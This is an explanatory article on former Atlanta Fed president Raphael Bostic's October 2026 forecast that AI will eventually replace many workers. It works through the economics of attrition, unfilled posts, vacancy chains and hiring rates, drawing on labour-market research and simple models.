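# Raphael Bostic's October 2026 forecast that AI will displace workers

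## What Bostic said, and what he did not say

Raphael Bostic is an American economist who was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta from June 2017 until he retired in February 2026. The Atlanta bank is one of twelve regional Reserve Banks in the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States. On 12 October 2026, Bostic told a technology conference in Atlanta that artificial intelligence had not yet replaced workers on a large scale but eventually would, and in "a fairly significant amount".

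Bostic also said that employers were becoming slower to replace workers who left, and were mostly not dismissing people to make room for AI. This makes his forecast harder to check than one about mass layoffs, because a layoff has a date and affects a particular person, while a vacancy that is never advertised leaves little record. "AI" here mostly means large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the software that companies build on them.

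### The talk in Atlanta

Public knowledge of the talk appears to come from a single news article. Alspach (2026), in *AI-Driven Replacement Of Workers Will Be ‘Fairly Significant’*, reported it the same afternoon for CRN, a trade publication for companies that sell and run information technology. CRN's parent, The Channel Company, organised the conference, XChange Best of Breed. No recording, transcript or second report has appeared, so only the sentences Alspach put in quotation marks are certainly Bostic's own.

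The event brings together more than 100 large or fast-growing "solution providers" with technology vendors and distributors, according to the organiser's description of the 2025 edition (The Channel Company, *XChange Events*). Solution providers choose, install and run IT for other organisations, so many of Bostic's listeners sell AI tools to employers and had a stake in the subject. Other speakers dwelt on the business AI would bring. Some touched on the same worry as Bostic. Alspach and Follett (2026), in *What's Next For AI, Security And The Channel*, quote Bill Brandel, who runs the distributor Ingram Micro's North American business, telling managers that every existing job would change and that staff who were not shown what was coming would be "locked up with fear".

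In Alspach's account, Bostic began by saying that businesses were still getting used to the new tools and that there was not much evidence that they were eliminating large parts of their workforce. "We've not seen wholesale replacements of offices or departments or tasks," he said. The aggregate data pointed to "something a bit more passive". Alspach explains this in his own words, writing that many employers had become more reluctant to replace workers who leave on their own, and that over time such decisions can add up to a massive change in staffing.

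Bostic then gave his forecast in two short sentences. "I think there is going to be replacement," he said, and he thought the amount would be fairly significant.

The rest of the talk, as reported, was about how workers see these changes. Bostic said that many of them "do not think they're going to capture any of these gains", and that this affects how willing they are to support AI or take part in its adoption. He wanted the industry to put more effort into imagining the jobs that AI could create. "What are those new job categories?" he asked, complaining of "a lack of imagination". As a result, he said, people who expect AI to disrupt their work "don't have anything else to fall back on". He was objecting that nobody had described the new jobs well enough for a worried employee to plan around, and he did not say that such jobs would fail to appear.

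The phrase "worker displacement" in the article's opening is Alspach's; Bostic's quoted word is "replacement". The link between unfilled posts and AI also comes from Alspach's paraphrase, not from a quotation. Firms leave posts empty for many reasons, and in the quoted sentences Bostic does not explain how he separated AI from the others or which aggregate data he had in mind.

### What counts as displacement

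The verb "replace" is ambiguous here. An employer can replace a clerk with software, or replace a clerk who has resigned with another clerk, and Alspach's article uses the word both ways a few lines apart. It is clearer to call hiring someone into a vacated post "refilling" and to keep "replacement" for what Bostic meant by it, AI doing work that people did. "Displacement" is a fall in the number of people employed to do certain work because a technology does it, whether through layoffs or through posts left unfilled.

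Labour statisticians call any end of a job at an employer a separation, whether the worker quits, is laid off, retires or dies. Workers decide to quit, whereas employers decide on layoffs, usually because they have too little work or money for the post. Attrition is the shrinking of a workforce because the employer does not replace everyone who quits, retires or dies. Suppose a firm has 200 employees, and in one year 20 quit, four retire and none are laid off. If the firm hires 18 people that year, it has 24 separations and ends with 194 employees. Its hires rate, the number of people hired in a month as a share of all employees, averages about 0.75 per cent.

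Researchers who look for AI's effect in such numbers usually sort occupations by AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or is already used for. The score does not measure job losses, and a lawyer with a high score may have more work than before. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself. For example, it might open a set of invoices, check each against a contract and write to the supplier about any that do not match. Agents matter to the argument because an employer can more easily do without a worker when software finishes the task than when it only helps with part of it.

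The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses "displaced" in a narrower sense. It counts only people aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was not enough work for them, or their employer abolished their position or shift.

If a clerk in an accounts office quits and the manager decides that software can do the work, the Bureau does not count her as displaced, because she chose to leave. The graduate who would have replaced her is not counted as displaced either. If he is looking for his first job, he appears in the unemployment figures as a new entrant to the labour force, and if he has found work in a shop, he appears as employed. AI has removed a job without changing the official number of displaced workers. If Bostic is right about how employers are behaving, that number is close to useless for testing his forecast.

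### What a Reserve Bank president hears

Bostic's authority on this question comes mainly from his old job. He began his career in 1995 as an economist at the Federal Reserve Board (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). He moved to the University of Southern California in 2001 and was an assistant secretary at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development from 2009 to 2012. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group's short biography, *Raphael W. Bostic*, lists home ownership, housing finance and neighbourhood change among his research fields. He is not known for academic work on technology and employment.

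The president of a Reserve Bank runs the bank, including its research and payments work, and sits on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Votes on the committee rotate among the regional presidents. Atlanta's president had no vote in 2025 or 2026, as MNI noted when Bostic announced his retirement, so in his last year he could take part in debates about rates but not vote on them. The Atlanta Fed's published job description for his successor also includes gathering "anecdotal regional economic intelligence" from directors and from business and community leaders. The bank's region covers Alabama, Florida, Georgia and parts of Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee.

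Bostic (2025) told the Atlanta Economics Club that one team at the bank had conducted more than 700 interviews with business decision-makers that year, alongside three regular surveys of executives. He said that the expectations firms reported in the surveys for prices, costs and sales had proved about as accurate as the best forecasts, but that the surveys had never been through a major economic turning point. A good record on next year's prices also does not show that managers can foresee how many people they will need once AI improves, which is harder to predict and which few of them have had to predict before.

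By October 2026 Bostic no longer had these resources. He left office when his term ended on 28 February 2026, as the Atlanta Fed (2025) had announced. He told Donastorg (2026), in *Raphael Bostic is ‘looking for the next chapter’ after leading Atlanta Fed*, that he then took a six-month sabbatical and did "nothing professional". He returned to public speaking in early September, at an event in Jackson, Mississippi. At the XChange conference he spoke as a private person, not for the Federal Reserve. Because AI changes quickly, it matters that he had lost regular access to the bank's interviews more than seven months earlier.

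### From Emory to the XChange conference

Bostic had made parts of this forecast by February 2025. While calling the labour market's performance incredibly good, he said that AI would probably mean fewer workers in some industries, and that there might be a wide gap in skills between the jobs AI destroyed and the jobs it created. investingLive's *Fed's Bostic:The labor market is performing incredibly well* (2025) only summarises these remarks in bullet points.

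At an economics banquet at Emory University in Atlanta on 14 April 2025, Bostic said someone at lunch had told him that the country would not need as many attorneys, because AI could gather much of the background for a case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Can the U.S. make more things?* (2025) reports his broader conclusion that disruption would arrive "throughout our income distribution, in a way that new technologies often don't". He said people who had spent years studying in the expectation of a secure, well-paid job could find that their education no longer assured them of one. He also thought AI might help make the American factory worker the most productive in the world. One remark over lunch is weak evidence about legal jobs, and he presented the point as a possibility.

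On 7 October 2025, Bostic spoke at Fisk University in Nashville, in a public conversation that the university hosted with the local chamber of commerce and the Atlanta Fed (2025). Central Banking's report of the event, *Bostic*, says he told the audience that the Federal Reserve had been following firms' use of AI for two years, and that in recent months companies had begun to say openly that they were willing to use bots instead of people. investingLive reported that his bank was looking at ways to train workers who lose their jobs to AI, and that he said no one thought catastrophe was on the horizon.

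Bostic's speech to the Atlanta Economics Club on 12 November is the fullest statement of his thinking, and the one that fits least well with his later forecast. He said growing numbers of decision-makers were coming to see technology "more as a replacement rather than a supplement for labor". He thought AI could spread faster than electricity or the steam engine had, because it is so accessible. He also reported that some firms were "slimming down through attrition", which he would describe again at the XChange conference, but in November he gave a different reason for it. The vast majority of the bank's contacts blamed their reluctance to add staff on rising costs, including materials, insurance, healthcare and wages, at a time when customers would not accept much higher prices. Later in the speech, he said AI *could* hold down demand for workers in the long term. A month afterwards, Bostic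 (2025), in *FOMC's Credibility on Inflation Could Be at Stake*, listed labour-saving technology as one of four causes of weak hiring.

Bostic connected AI and hiring more directly at the Rotary Club of Atlanta on 2 February 2026. RISMedia (2026) reported him as saying that businesses wanted AI to handle entry-level work and were holding off on hiring because they were "hopeful" of working out how. These employers are acting on what they expect AI to do, so they may have to hire after all if it falls short. That month he also told Reuters, in an interview carried by Business Recorder, that employers might not need as many workers as they once did.

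Bostic's prediction grew firmer, from "potentially" at Emory to "there is going to be replacement" in October 2026. It is less clear how much his evidence grew. In November 2025 he explained firms shrinking as people leave in terms of costs, and by October 2026 he was explaining the same observation in terms of AI. Employers may well have changed their reasons in those eleven months, as AI systems improved a great deal, but nothing in Alspach's report shows that their reasons changed.

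### What the forecast leaves open

Bostic gave no number. "A fairly significant amount" could describe one per cent of the roughly 160 million people working in the United States, which is 1.6 million, or ten per cent, which is 16 million. He also did not say whether he meant all the jobs that AI removes or the net loss after counting the new jobs it creates. His remarks about missing job categories suggest he meant all the jobs removed, but this is a guess.

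He gave no date either. "Eventually" is Alspach's word, and it sets no year by which the forecast could turn out false. He presented no model that estimated what AI can do, how many firms would adopt it, and how many people those firms would then employ. The report of the October talk has no list of occupations, although he had mentioned attorneys when he spoke at Emory and entry-level jobs when he spoke at the Rotary Club.

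As worded, the forecast is almost impossible to refute. If employment holds up in 2028, its defenders can say that the replacement is still coming. His account of the present is much easier to check. If it is right, layoffs should be low while the hires rate falls. Hiring should have weakened more in occupations with high AI exposure than in similar ones with low exposure, and more at firms that use AI heavily than at competitors that do not. Employers who leave jobs unfilled should be able to name the work that AI has taken over, or at least the work they expect it to take over. If hiring has instead fallen by about as much among roofers and nurses as among bookkeepers and programmers, costs, interest rates or caution would explain it better than AI does.

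## How time saved by AI becomes a post left unfilled

Two employees at Ocean Solutions, an Ashburn, Virginia, company that runs IT for other businesses, used to spend about four days a month checking that bills matched what the company had bought and supplied. With AI, one employee now finishes the work in 30 to 45 minutes, chief executive Ahmed Mahmood told Alspach.

Two people working four eight-hour days put in 64 hours, so the company gets back about 63 hours a month, or about 0.4 of a full-time post at 160 hours a month. That time is split between the two people, who each have a fifth of their time free. If the company dismissed one of them, the other could not take on all the remaining work. Mahmood uses the time to "grow the client base and not add operations staff to accommodate".

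Alspach does not give the size of the operations team. Suppose it has ten people and that their work grows in proportion to the number of clients. The saving lets them serve about 4 per cent more clients. If the company wins no new clients and one of the ten resigns, the other nine must do the work of 9.6 people, and the manager will probably refill the post. Two more savings of the same size would reduce the work to that of 8.8 people, and she could leave the post empty.

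Mahmood has avoided hiring people he would otherwise have needed as Ocean Solutions grew. He describes no fall in staff numbers, so the company has not displaced anyone in the strict sense. The figures are his own, and he presumably mentioned this task because AI did it so well.

### When saved time lowers the need for staff

Whether a firm needs fewer people after a saving like this depends largely on how much more its customers will buy. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the condition in a few lines. Assume that labour is the only cost and that competition makes firms pass every saving on to customers. The price is then the wage divided by productivity (output per worker), so a 10 per cent rise in productivity lowers the price by about 10 per cent. Let e be the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent, which economists call the price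 elasticity of demand. The firm needs as many workers as its sales divided by its productivity, which gives, for small changes:

percentage change in staff = (e − 1) × percentage change in productivity

If each worker produces 10 per cent more and e is 0.5, sales grow by 5 per cent and the firm needs about 5 per cent fewer people. If e is 1.5, sales grow by 15 per cent and the firm needs about 5 per cent more people. If e is 1, sales grow by 10 per cent and the firm needs the same number of people.

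Both cases have happened in American cotton textiles. Bessen estimates that labour productivity in the industry rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, yet employment grew because people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth. Cloth had been so expensive that people found new uses for it each time the price fell. By the second half of the twentieth century, most people had the cloth they wanted, so lower prices increased sales only a little. The number of production workers in the broadwoven textile industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though trade caused some of the later losses. It is hard to know in advance which stage IT support or bookkeeping has reached.

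Ocean Solutions does not fit the assumption about prices. Mahmood said the company had generally kept its prices stable, so its clients have no new reason to buy more. If prices stay fixed, a 10 per cent gain in productivity cuts the need for staff by about 9 per cent, unless the company gains new clients in some other way, such as through a bigger sales effort.

Assuming that labour is the only cost also makes the outcome look better for workers than it would be. If wages make up 40 per cent of a firm's costs, the same gain lowers its price by only about 4 per cent. With e at 1.5, sales then rise by 6 per cent and the firm needs about 4 per cent fewer staff. e is usually larger for one firm than for its whole industry, because a firm that cuts its price takes customers from competitors. Ocean Solutions could therefore grow and hire while the total number of IT support jobs fell.

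The productivity figure in Bessen's formula also has to cover the whole job. Billing reconciliation became around a hundred times faster, but that saves the imaginary team of ten only 4 per cent of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts most gains in real workplaces at 15 to 30 per cent, but these are gains on particular tasks. Putting them straight into the formula would overstate the effect on staffing, whether staffing rises or falls.

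Managers' expectations fit the idea that demand matters. In the survey behind *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 41.9 per cent of firms that had falling revenue and foresaw further declines expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5 per cent of other firms.

### One task or all of them

Employees can also spend the time they save on the rest of their work. Stoller (2026) describes an executive who had AI schedule job interviews and moved the staff who had done the scheduling to finding candidates and working with hiring managers on feedback. How well this protects a job depends on how many of its tasks AI can do. Software that files a manager's expense reports leaves her more time for her other tasks. A customer service chatbot does part of almost every task a call-centre worker has, so there is little other work for him to move to.

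Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, turned this idea into a model and tested it on publicly traded American companies. Leaving out effects on the whole economy, their equation for a job at a given firm comes to this:

change in employment ≈ −a × average exposure + b × concentration of exposure + effect of the firm's growth

Average exposure is the mean exposure of the job's tasks, with more weight on the important ones. Concentration is the variance, which measures how far the tasks' exposures are from that mean. If a job has two equally important tasks, each with an exposure of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the concentration is zero. If the exposures are 1 and 0, the average is still 0.5 but the concentration is 0.25. In the model, employment then falls less, or even rises. The number a is positive when firms can replace labour with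 software within a task more easily than they can replace one occupation's work with another's.

Hampole and colleagues measured exposure to AI using about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job advertisements. They identified employees who built AI systems for their own companies, and used a language model to extract more than a million descriptions of what the systems did. They compared these with about 20,000 task descriptions in the US Department of Labor's occupational database. A task counted as exposed to a system if their descriptions were more alike than 95 per cent of all such pairs. The same occupation could therefore have different exposure scores at JPMorgan Chase and Walmart, which use AI for different things.

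Companies that adopt AI tend to be larger and more profitable than others, so a simple comparison between the two groups would be misleading. To avoid this problem, Hampole and colleagues looked at which universities each company had recruited from between 2005 and 2009. Some of those universities later produced many AI specialists, which made AI cheaper to adopt for companies that already hired there. BNY Mellon and State Street, for example, are similar financial companies, but BNY Mellon recruited mainly around Pennsylvania and New York, while State Street did so in New England.

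In Hampole and colleagues' preferred estimate, a job whose average exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the mean) lost about 14.5 per cent of its share of the company's employment over five years. An increase of one standard deviation in concentration raised that share by about 7.5 per cent. Employment also grew faster at companies that adopted more AI, by 6.8 percentage points over five years for each standard deviation of adoption. When they combined these effects, most of the losses disappeared. Within companies, well-paid and highly exposed jobs shrank by about 3.1 per cent relative to the least exposed ones, but growth at the companies that used AI slightly more than offset this.

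This is good evidence that AI can take over tasks without reducing employment in the jobs that contain them, but weaker evidence against Bostic's forecast. The method compares jobs with each other, so it would not detect a fall in employment that was the same percentage everywhere. The data on AI use end in 2023 and mostly cover older, specialised systems for work such as detecting fraud or forecasting sales. Legal occupations, which include the lawyers Bostic singled out at Emory, grew by 7.6 per cent relative to the average, partly because those systems did very little legal work. A language model that can search, draft, summarise and calculate affects more of a job's tasks at once. That raises average exposure without necessarily concentrating it in a few tasks, which is the bad case for employment in the model.

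More recent data suggest that workers are still moving between tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) find that since language models arrived, workers with high AI exposure have changed activities within their jobs noticeably more, relative to other workers. Their rates of finding jobs and moving to new ones have fallen more than other workers' rates. People with jobs seem to be adapting within them, while those trying to get in from outside find it harder.

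### A faster step or a finished process

An AI assistant speeds up one step, and a person checks the result before going on to the next. With an agent, the person checks only the final result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this difference can change the human time a process takes. The numbers below come from the paper, but the billing steps and the minutes are only an illustration.

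| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes to instruct AI and check it once | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting records | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Settling odd items | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Drafting the statement | 8 | 4 | 90% |

The process takes 39 minutes by hand. An AI assistant saves time only on the statement, which takes a worker 4.4 minutes on average with AI, including failed attempts. Collecting records with AI would take just over 26 minutes and settling odd items nearly 12. Both are slower than working by hand, so the worker doesn't use AI for them, and the total falls only to 35.4 minutes.

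An agent that runs all three steps succeeds about 26 per cent of the time, so the worker has to start it about four times on average. But each attempt takes only four minutes of her time, to check the statement, so the total falls to 15.6 minutes. AI therefore settles the odd items although it is bad at them, because stopping for a person to settle them would take more time than the extra failures do.

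The result depends on the worker noticing every failure, and on a long process taking no longer to check than a short one. Bills may not meet these conditions, because a wrong total can look normal and finding the mistake may mean going through the records again. If checking takes much longer, or mistakes reach clients, the agent's advantage shrinks.

Demirer and colleagues also explain why better AI may bring employers little benefit for some time and then a lot. In another of their examples, two neighbouring steps take eight minutes each by hand, and checking AI's work takes six. If AI is equally reliable at both steps and is given them together, improvements save no time until it succeeds at each step about 61 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent the pair takes 12.2 minutes instead of 16, and at 90 per cent it takes 7.4. A manager could therefore have good reason to leave staffing unchanged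 through several versions of a model and change it after the next.

Alspach does not describe the tool at Ocean Solutions, but the fall from 64 hours to less than one suggests that it carries out a whole process rather than speeding up one step. AI assistants mostly save a little time for each of many workers, and employers cannot easily combine those savings into one post to leave unfilled. An agent can take over most of one person's work, so if that person left, a replacement would have little to do.

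### Why employers wait for someone to leave

Even then, an employer may prefer to wait for her to leave, because dismissing her usually means severance pay and perhaps legal costs. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, includes these costs in a simulated labour market of 300 workers and 25 firms. A firm dismisses a worker only if AI would save more in wages over twelve periods than the dismissal costs. If AI costs 70 per cent of a wage, the firm saves 3.6 periods' wages, enough to cover a dismissal cost of two periods' wages but not one of eight. When a worker has already left, the firm has no dismissal cost to recover, so even a small saving is enough for it to use AI instead of filling the post.

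When dismissal was so expensive that it never happened, AI still left five of the 300 simulated workers without jobs, because it took openings they would have filled. At the lower dismissal cost, AI left about twelve without jobs. Fofanah chose the numbers to show a mechanism, so they do not predict how real job losses would divide between layoffs and reduced hiring.

Layoffs also affect the people who stay. In a commentary arguing against job cuts, Fortune (2025) reported that 74 per cent of employees who survived layoffs said their own productivity had fallen. The firm also loses what the dismissed worker knew. A billing clerk may know which clients dispute their charges and which contracts have unusual terms, and she is probably the best person to check the AI's output.

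The risk that the tool disappoints is another reason to leave a post empty rather than dismiss someone. A manager who has left a post empty can advertise it six months later, but one who has dismissed someone has paid severance and must also recruit and train a successor. Waiting is therefore attractive to managers who expect a lot of AI but have not yet seen it work, like the employers Bostic described in February. CFO Brew reports that the research firm Gartner found some companies had similarly paused hiring in anticipation of productivity gains. Gartner linked only 13 per cent of layoffs in the second half of 2025 to AI in any way.

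An employer who relies on attrition to cut staff cannot choose who leaves. AI may free up a billing clerk's time in the same month that a network engineer resigns, and the clerk cannot do the engineer's job. Leaving posts unfilled therefore works best in large teams where people do similar work and often leave.

Wage records point to few layoffs in the early years. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026) linked a government survey of firms to tax data up to 2023. Of the firms that used AI, 83 per cent reported no change in their workforce because of it, 10 per cent had expanded and 6 per cent had cut jobs. After a firm adopted AI, its more exposed workers were on average no more likely than their colleagues to have the kind of drop in earnings that suggests a layoff. But at shrinking firms, exposed workers' pay fell behind by roughly 6 to 7 per cent.

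*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that firms adjust through hiring. It studies GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, at 5,414 companies. All of them already stored code on GitHub's platform, under contracts that set dates for a review with the supplier. They had agreed these dates before Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023. Companies with early reviews tended to adopt Copilot sooner, for a reason unrelated to their hiring plans, so Raymond and Dillon could compare them with companies still waiting for their reviews.

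Among companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of technical staff was 29 per cent lower a year later, down from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Separations did not change. Companies also advertised fewer technical posts but took no longer to fill them, which suggests that they wanted fewer people rather than had trouble finding them. Reviews held before Copilot existed had no such effect, and reviews after its launch did not affect the hiring of accountants. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but a company selling Copilot would probably not want to publicise a fall in hiring.

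Copilot in those years mostly completed lines of code and answered questions, so even an assistant was enough to make companies hire less. The reduction in hiring each quarter was less than 0.2 per cent of the average company's workforce, and Raymond and Dillon found no change in the total number of technical staff after a year.

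## How unfilled posts add up without layoffs

Few managers would notice a drop in hiring as small as the one at the companies that adopted Copilot, but a company that shrank by 0.2 per cent every quarter would be about 4 per cent smaller after five years. Bostic's forecast depends on small decisions adding up in this way.

Let s be the share of staff who leave each month, and r the share of their posts that the employer refills. Each month the firm loses s of its people and hires back s × r, so it keeps 1 − s(1 − r) of the previous month's headcount. After t months:

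headcount = starting headcount × (1 − s(1 − r))^t

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, 2 per cent of them quit or retire each month, and it refills 90 per cent of their posts. In the first month 20 people leave and 18 arrive. The firm has 976 employees after one year and 887 after five, without any layoffs. Over the five years about 1,130 people leave and the firm hires about 1,020, or 17 a month, so someone reading its job advertisements could think it was doing well.

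If only 1 per cent leave each month, the firm still has 942 employees after five years. The firm shrinks more slowly when fewer people quit, even if the employer is just as keen to cut staff. To shrink by 10 per cent in two years, it can refill 78 per cent of vacated posts if 2 per cent of staff leave each month, but only 56 per cent if 1 per cent leave.

These numbers are illustrative, but a 90 per cent refill rate is realistic. Schoefer and Mercan (2019), in *Jobs and Matches*, followed West German workplaces with at least 50 employees from 1993 to 2008. Each additional quit was associated with 0.74 to 1.0 additional hires in the same year. A firm that refills nine posts in ten is therefore behaving normally, and it shrinks only if it creates too few new posts to make up the difference. The formula can describe particular firms and occupations, but so far it does not describe the American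 economy as a whole, where employers still create enough new posts. In April 2026 hires slightly exceeded separations, at 3.2 per cent of jobs against 3.1 per cent, according to Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed.

### Why employers usually refill a post

When a worker leaves to look after a child, her job remains as profitable as before (*Vacant Jobs*, 2023), so her employer has a reason to replace her. The employer has also already paid for her desk and equipment and worked out how her tasks fit with everyone else's. In *Vacancy Chains* (2022), Elsby, Michaels and colleagues argue that these sunk costs explain why so many workplaces keep returning to the same size.

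Their evidence comes from payroll records covering about five million private workplaces. About 55 per cent had the same number of employees from one quarter to the next, 35 per cent had the same number two years later, and 29 per cent four years later. Many of these workplaces are small, but workers still left and were replaced. In a separate government survey, workplaces with the same headcount two years apart had hired the equivalent of 35 per cent of their workforce in the meantime.

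Elsby and colleagues then built a model in which a firm's behaviour depends on how much one more worker would add to its output. The firm creates posts when that amount is high, and hires only to replace workers who leave when it is middling. When the amount is low, the firm neither hires nor dismisses anyone and shrinks by "natural wastage". If it falls further, the firm starts laying people off.

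The model does not include AI, but software that reduces how much another clerk would contribute could lead a firm to switch from replacing workers who leave to natural wastage. Bostic is in effect saying that more firms are now making this switch.

### The openings behind an unfilled post

Six days before Bostic's talk, Atlanta Fed economist Paul Mohnen and his former colleague David Lee wrote in *Rising Labor Market Anxiety and Declining Quits* (2026) that roughly half of all U.S. vacancies come from employers refilling posts. Bostic's interim successor, Cheryl Venable, repeated the figure in November in *Formulating Good Monetary Policy Requires Lots of Listening* (2026) and credited it to Mohnen.

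Mohnen and Lee took the "about half" figure from two earlier studies, one of German job openings and one of American hires. Schoefer and Mercan used a survey that asked German employers why their most recent opening had arisen, and 56 per cent of the openings followed a departure. Elsby and colleagues estimated that refilling made up about 45 per cent of American hires between 2000 and 2016, counting a hire as a refill whenever the same workplace had lost someone to a quit in the same quarter. If five billing clerks quit and the workplace hired five engineers that quarter, all five hires would count. When they looked only at hires by workplaces whose headcount had changed by no more than two people or 2 per cent, the share was nearly 40 per cent. "About half" is a reasonable round number for the United States, though perhaps a little high.

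The share matters because a worker who changes jobs leaves an opening behind. Suppose an insurer creates a post and hires an analyst from a bank to fill it. The bank replaces her with someone from an accounting firm, which then hires an unemployed graduate. One new post has led to three hires. Economists call this a vacancy chain, and it ends with the graduate because he had no job to leave.

Now suppose the bank decides that AI can do the analyst's old work and leaves the post unfilled. The accounting firm keeps its employee and has no job to advertise, so the graduate stays unemployed, even though he never applied to the bank and the accounting firm may not use AI at all. Hiring falls at both firms, so a researcher comparing them could wrongly conclude that AI was not the cause.

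The length of a chain depends on p, the chance that filling one opening creates another. If p is the same at every step, one new post leads on average to 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) hires. In Elsby and colleagues' model, fitted to American data, the average is about two, which corresponds to a p of 0.5. If employers went from refilling every post to refilling nine in ten, p would fall to 0.45 and the average to about 1.8 hires, a drop of about 9 per cent.

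The economist Robert Hall objected to an early version of this theory. He argued that when unemployment is steady, somebody must lose a job for every unemployed person who finds one, so the chain does not end with the graduate. Schoefer and Mercan reply that refilling can raise total employment as long as employers do not respond by creating fewer new posts. They reviewed 15 empirical studies and concluded that such crowding out was very limited in the short run. Over a decade it could be much larger, since other employers would have time to create posts for the people the bank and the accounting firm did not hire. Adding up the chains therefore gives a better estimate of AI's effect over the next year or two than of its long-term effect.

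Even if employers refill every post, openings can disappear because fewer people quit. Schoefer and Mercan estimate that American job openings fell by about 30 per cent in the recession of 2007 to 2009, and would have fallen by only about 20 per cent if quits had created as many openings as before. Mohnen and Lee think something similar is happening now, with workers staying in their old jobs for fear of losing a new one. They mention rising costs, uncertainty about policy and labour-saving technology such as AI as reasons for weak demand for workers. The Cleveland Fed's *The “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026) gives an older cause, a decline in job changing that began by the early 1980s. It attributes about half of that decline to an ageing and better-educated population.

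A fall in openings is therefore poor evidence that AI is taking over work. A better measure would be r, the share of vacated posts that employers refill. The US Census Bureau publishes a similar figure, a count of each workplace's hires minus its growth in employment, but this does not show why an employer left a post empty.

### Higher unemployment from slower hiring

To see what fewer openings do to unemployment, let s now stand for something narrower, the share of employed people who move into unemployment each month. People who go straight to another job are not included. Let f be the job-finding rate, the share of unemployed people who find work in a month, and u the unemployment rate. Each month s(1 − u) of the labour force enters unemployment and fu leaves it for a job. Unemployment is steady when the two are equal:

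s(1 − u) = fu, so u = s/(s + f)

If s is 1.2 per cent and f is 27 per cent, again as an illustration, unemployment settles at about 4.3 per cent. If f falls to 22 per cent and s does not change, it settles at about 5.2 per cent. In a labour force the size of America's, that is about 1.5 million more unemployed people, with no extra layoffs. The same share of workers become unemployed each month, but they take an average of 4.5 months to find work instead of 3.7.

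Unemployment adjusts much faster than the imaginary firm shrinks. The gap between actual unemployment and its new steady level closes by s + f, or about 23 per cent, every month, so four-fifths of the rise happens within six months. If unfilled posts were greatly reducing job finding, the unemployment rate would rise noticeably within a year.

The monthly rate f has fallen by about five percentage points, from about 30 per cent in 2023 to about 25 per cent in mid-2026, according to *The Low Hire Low Fire Economy* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist. With s at 1.2 per cent, the formula gives a rise in unemployment from 3.8 to 4.6 per cent. The actual unemployment rate rose by a similar amount, from a low of 3.4 per cent in 2023 to 4.3 per cent in January 2026. The formula gives the same result whatever made employers hire less, so the match can't show whether AI played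 a part.

However, a low hires rate does not have to mean high unemployment. O'Trakoun (2026), in *A JOLTing Labor Market Situation?*, calculated that the hires rate of January 2026 would have meant unemployment of between 6 and 10 per cent if the pre-pandemic pattern had held. Unemployment was lower partly because the hires rate also counts people who move straight from one job to another. When fewer of them move, hires fall without anyone becoming unemployed. Ageing and lower immigration have also sharply slowed the growth of the labour force, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Does Improved Jobs Growth Signal a Labor Market Turnaround?*. With fewer newcomers looking for work, employers can hire fewer people without adding to unemployment.

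The formula also leaves out people who have no job and are not looking for one. A student who gives up on finding a first job and stays at university is not counted as unemployed, so u does not rise, although employment is lower than it would have been. The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* tracks such people separately for this reason. If AI mainly closes off first jobs, part of its effect will not show up in the unemployment rate.

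### How routine jobs disappeared

The United States has already had one long decline of this kind, in routine jobs. These are jobs a worker can do largely by following set instructions, and economists usually include most office, sales, factory, construction and transport work. In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) used a monthly government survey of households to study how people moved in and out of these jobs from 1976 to 2012. Over that time, the share of people aged 16 to 75 with a routine job fell from a peak of 36.1 per cent to 27.0 per cent.

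Routine employment might have fallen because fewer people were getting into these jobs or because more were leaving. To separate the two, Cortes and colleagues recalculated employment month by month, holding one kind of movement at a time at its rate from before the decline. The table shows how much smaller the fall would then have been.

| Movement held at its earlier rate | Reduction in the fall up to early 2007 | Reduction in the fall up to end of 2012 |
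|---|---|---|
| From unemployment into routine jobs | 17% | 37% |
| From outside the labour force into routine jobs | 5% | 29% |
| From routine jobs out of the labour force | 12% | 0% |
| All three together | 34% | 64% |

Most laid-off workers go into unemployment, but changes in how often routine workers did so had essentially no effect on the long decline in routine jobs. It became far harder for unemployed routine workers to return to routine work. In the late 1970s, 23.1 per cent of unemployed people whose last job was routine manual work found another such job each month. After the middle of 2009, 13.9 per cent did.

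Changes in young people's chances of getting into routine jobs, and of staying in them, contributed more to the decline in those jobs than changes in any other age group. Cortes and colleagues estimate that an ageing and better-educated population accounts for at most 30 per cent of the decline in routine manual jobs and less than 10 per cent of the decline in office and sales jobs.

This is the best historical support for the mechanism Bostic describes. Routine jobs fell by a quarter relative to the population, mainly because fewer people got into them. But the table also shows that most of this effect came late. The two ways into routine jobs explain only about a fifth of the fall up to early 2007. They became important after the Great Recession, when job finding dropped in every group of occupations, though more in routine ones. Entry rates also don't separate posts that employers stopped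 refilling from new posts they never created, so they can't show how much of the decline was strictly attrition.

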